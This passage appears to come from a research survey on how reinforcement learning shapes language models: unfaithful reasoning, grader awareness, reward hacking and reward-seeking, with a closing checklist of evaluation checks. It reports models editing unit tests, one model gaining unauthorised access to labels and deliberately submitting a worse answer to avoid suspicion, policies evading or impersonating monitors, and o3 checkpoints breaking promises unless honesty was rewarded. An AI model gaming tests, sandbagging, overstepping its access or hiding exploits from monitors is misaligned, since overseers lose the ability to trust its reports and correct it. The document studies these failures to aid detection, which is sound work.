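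Reasoning can also leave out something that determined the answer. A common test is to add a hint to the prompt, such as a note that an expert favours option C, and check whether the hint appears in the reasoning when the model switches to C. If the model switches on 40 questions and the hint appears in its reasoning on 10 of them, the reasoning included the cause in a quarter of those cases.

Related evidence comes from models that attend to how they are being graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied two checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. In tests designed to reveal such behaviour, the checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without mentioning the grader. The paper also cites an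 Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

### Exploiting the reward

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The policy that learned to write "python" to fool a faulty arithmetic checker is a simple case. More capable models find more elaborate exploits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks with unit tests as the only reward, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues also describe an incident from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious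 if anyone checks".

Learning to exploit the reward in training can change how a model behaves elsewhere. The main evidence is Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Højmark and colleagues summarise it as showing that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers didn't intend can make it misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study when listing sabotage of research among the possible consequences of reward hacking. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that using it is no longer disobedience. Later work found that some misbehaviour can remain.

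Subtracting reward for exploits that an automated monitor flags can train the policy to find exploits that the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues cite policies that learned to hack too subtly for a judge to notice, or to impersonate the judge.

Their alternative, GRAFT, adds a removable set of parameters to the model. When the monitor flags a response, the update changes only those parameters, which are deleted after training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports that this reduced or stopped the unintended behaviour while keeping the gains on the intended task. It worked even on exploits that the monitor couldn't detect, in settings where penalties had taught models to hack without being detected. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters and simple monitors, so it is unclear how well the method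 would work against a model that can deceive a strong monitor.

### Siding with the grader

A model could learn only one exploit, or it could learn the general habit of working out what the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call *reward-seeking*. Either kind of model is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers intend, because all three behave well when the grader rewards good behaviour.

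Their test changes what the model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents (memos, articles, training manuals) in which the grader prefers one thing and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the leadership's. They used fine-tuning because a model that read such odd claims in its prompt might not believe them, or might recognise them as a test.

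In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often two checkpoints of o3 broke that promise. Both checkpoints came from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
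|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents. The large change came when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, so the model could behave honestly but did so mainly when it expected a reward. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

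The pattern also appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks at each of four checkpoints. The grader's preference had more influence at the later checkpoints than at the early ones, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. On one style choice, Redwood's test-editing models also shifted further towards the grader than the original models did. The average shift rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

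All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, and a first attempt to repeat the result elsewhere failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported no such growth in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result may only mean that the documents didn't work, since their own recipe took many attempts. Olmo 3 may also have had too little reinforcement learning for reward-seeking to develop. The o3 result is good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training, but not that it usually does.

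### Why such a habit might spread

A policy can earn a high reward in every training environment by learning a separate trick for each one, or by learning a general habit of inferring what the grader rewards. Suppose a run makes 10,000 updates. With 10 environments, about 1,000 updates can reinforce each trick. With 1,000 environments, only about 10 can, while all 10,000 can reinforce the general habit in either case.

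*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it starts out rarer, as long as the environments are varied enough. When the initial frequency of reward-seeking and the variety of environments are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and the cases where it doesn't is nearly a straight line.

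*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 3, 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a general framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team checked it against real training runs. Explanations of why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test them.

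Reward-seeking and honest problem-solving both work across environments, so a greater variety of environments does not by itself favour reward-seeking. A reward-seeker scores higher only where the grader makes mistakes, which gives teams a reason to fix faulty graders in every environment, including the small ones.

### The reward or the algorithm?

Most of these problems come from what the reward measures, and would arise under any method that maximises it. Mang and colleagues kept PPO and changed only the reward, and the number of Miracle Steps fell by 71%. The arithmetic of guessing is also the same whichever algorithm is used. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), similarly traces errors in credit assignment, length bias and unfaithful reasoning to a single tension between maximising an imperfect score and reasoning well.

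The o3 results belong in this general category too, because Højmark and colleagues describe the training only as outcome-based reinforcement learning.

A few effects do depend on the method. A group average rewards harmless errors in a correct response, whereas an exact value model would neither reward nor penalize them. Clipping can make a policy's most common answers more common even under random rewards, which adds to overconfidence. A policy can also learn to exploit a value model whose predictions serve as the reward, as they did in RFPO. None of the experiments in this section compares PPO with a value model against GRPO on soundness, calibration or reward-seeking, so they give no evidence for choosing between the two on those grounds.

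### Checks before a model is trusted

How much checking a model needs depends on its use. A team can tolerate some unsound reasoning if it runs every generated program through a thorough test suite, but not if it acts on answers nobody can verify.

1. **Grade the steps of correct answers**, and report the unsound share separately for problems that the starting model rarely solved. If a judge model does the grading, first give it solutions with planted errors to see whether it catches them. Finding no flaws in 100 solutions still allows a true rate of up to about 3%.

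2. **Ask for the answer without reasoning.** If the model gets it right, the problem says little about whether the model can derive it.

3. **Include questions that have no answer or lack necessary information.** Count how often the model invents one. On ordinary new questions, compare stated confidence with accuracy and report the squared error as well.

4. **Cut the reasoning short and plant hints.** Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer, or that hides a hint the model used, is not a safe basis for monitoring it.

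5. **Score the final policy with a verifier that played no part in training.** A gap between the two scores points to an exploit. So does success on tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, such as code that must pass two contradictory tests.

6. **Keep at least one monitor out of the reward**, so that the policy has had no chance to learn what it misses. Read some unflagged rollouts by hand, because a falling number of alarms can mean fewer exploits or better hidden ones.

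7. **Test for reward-seeking at several checkpoints.** Run the same test on a model deliberately trained to please its grader. If it fails to detect that model, a negative result on the real one means nothing.
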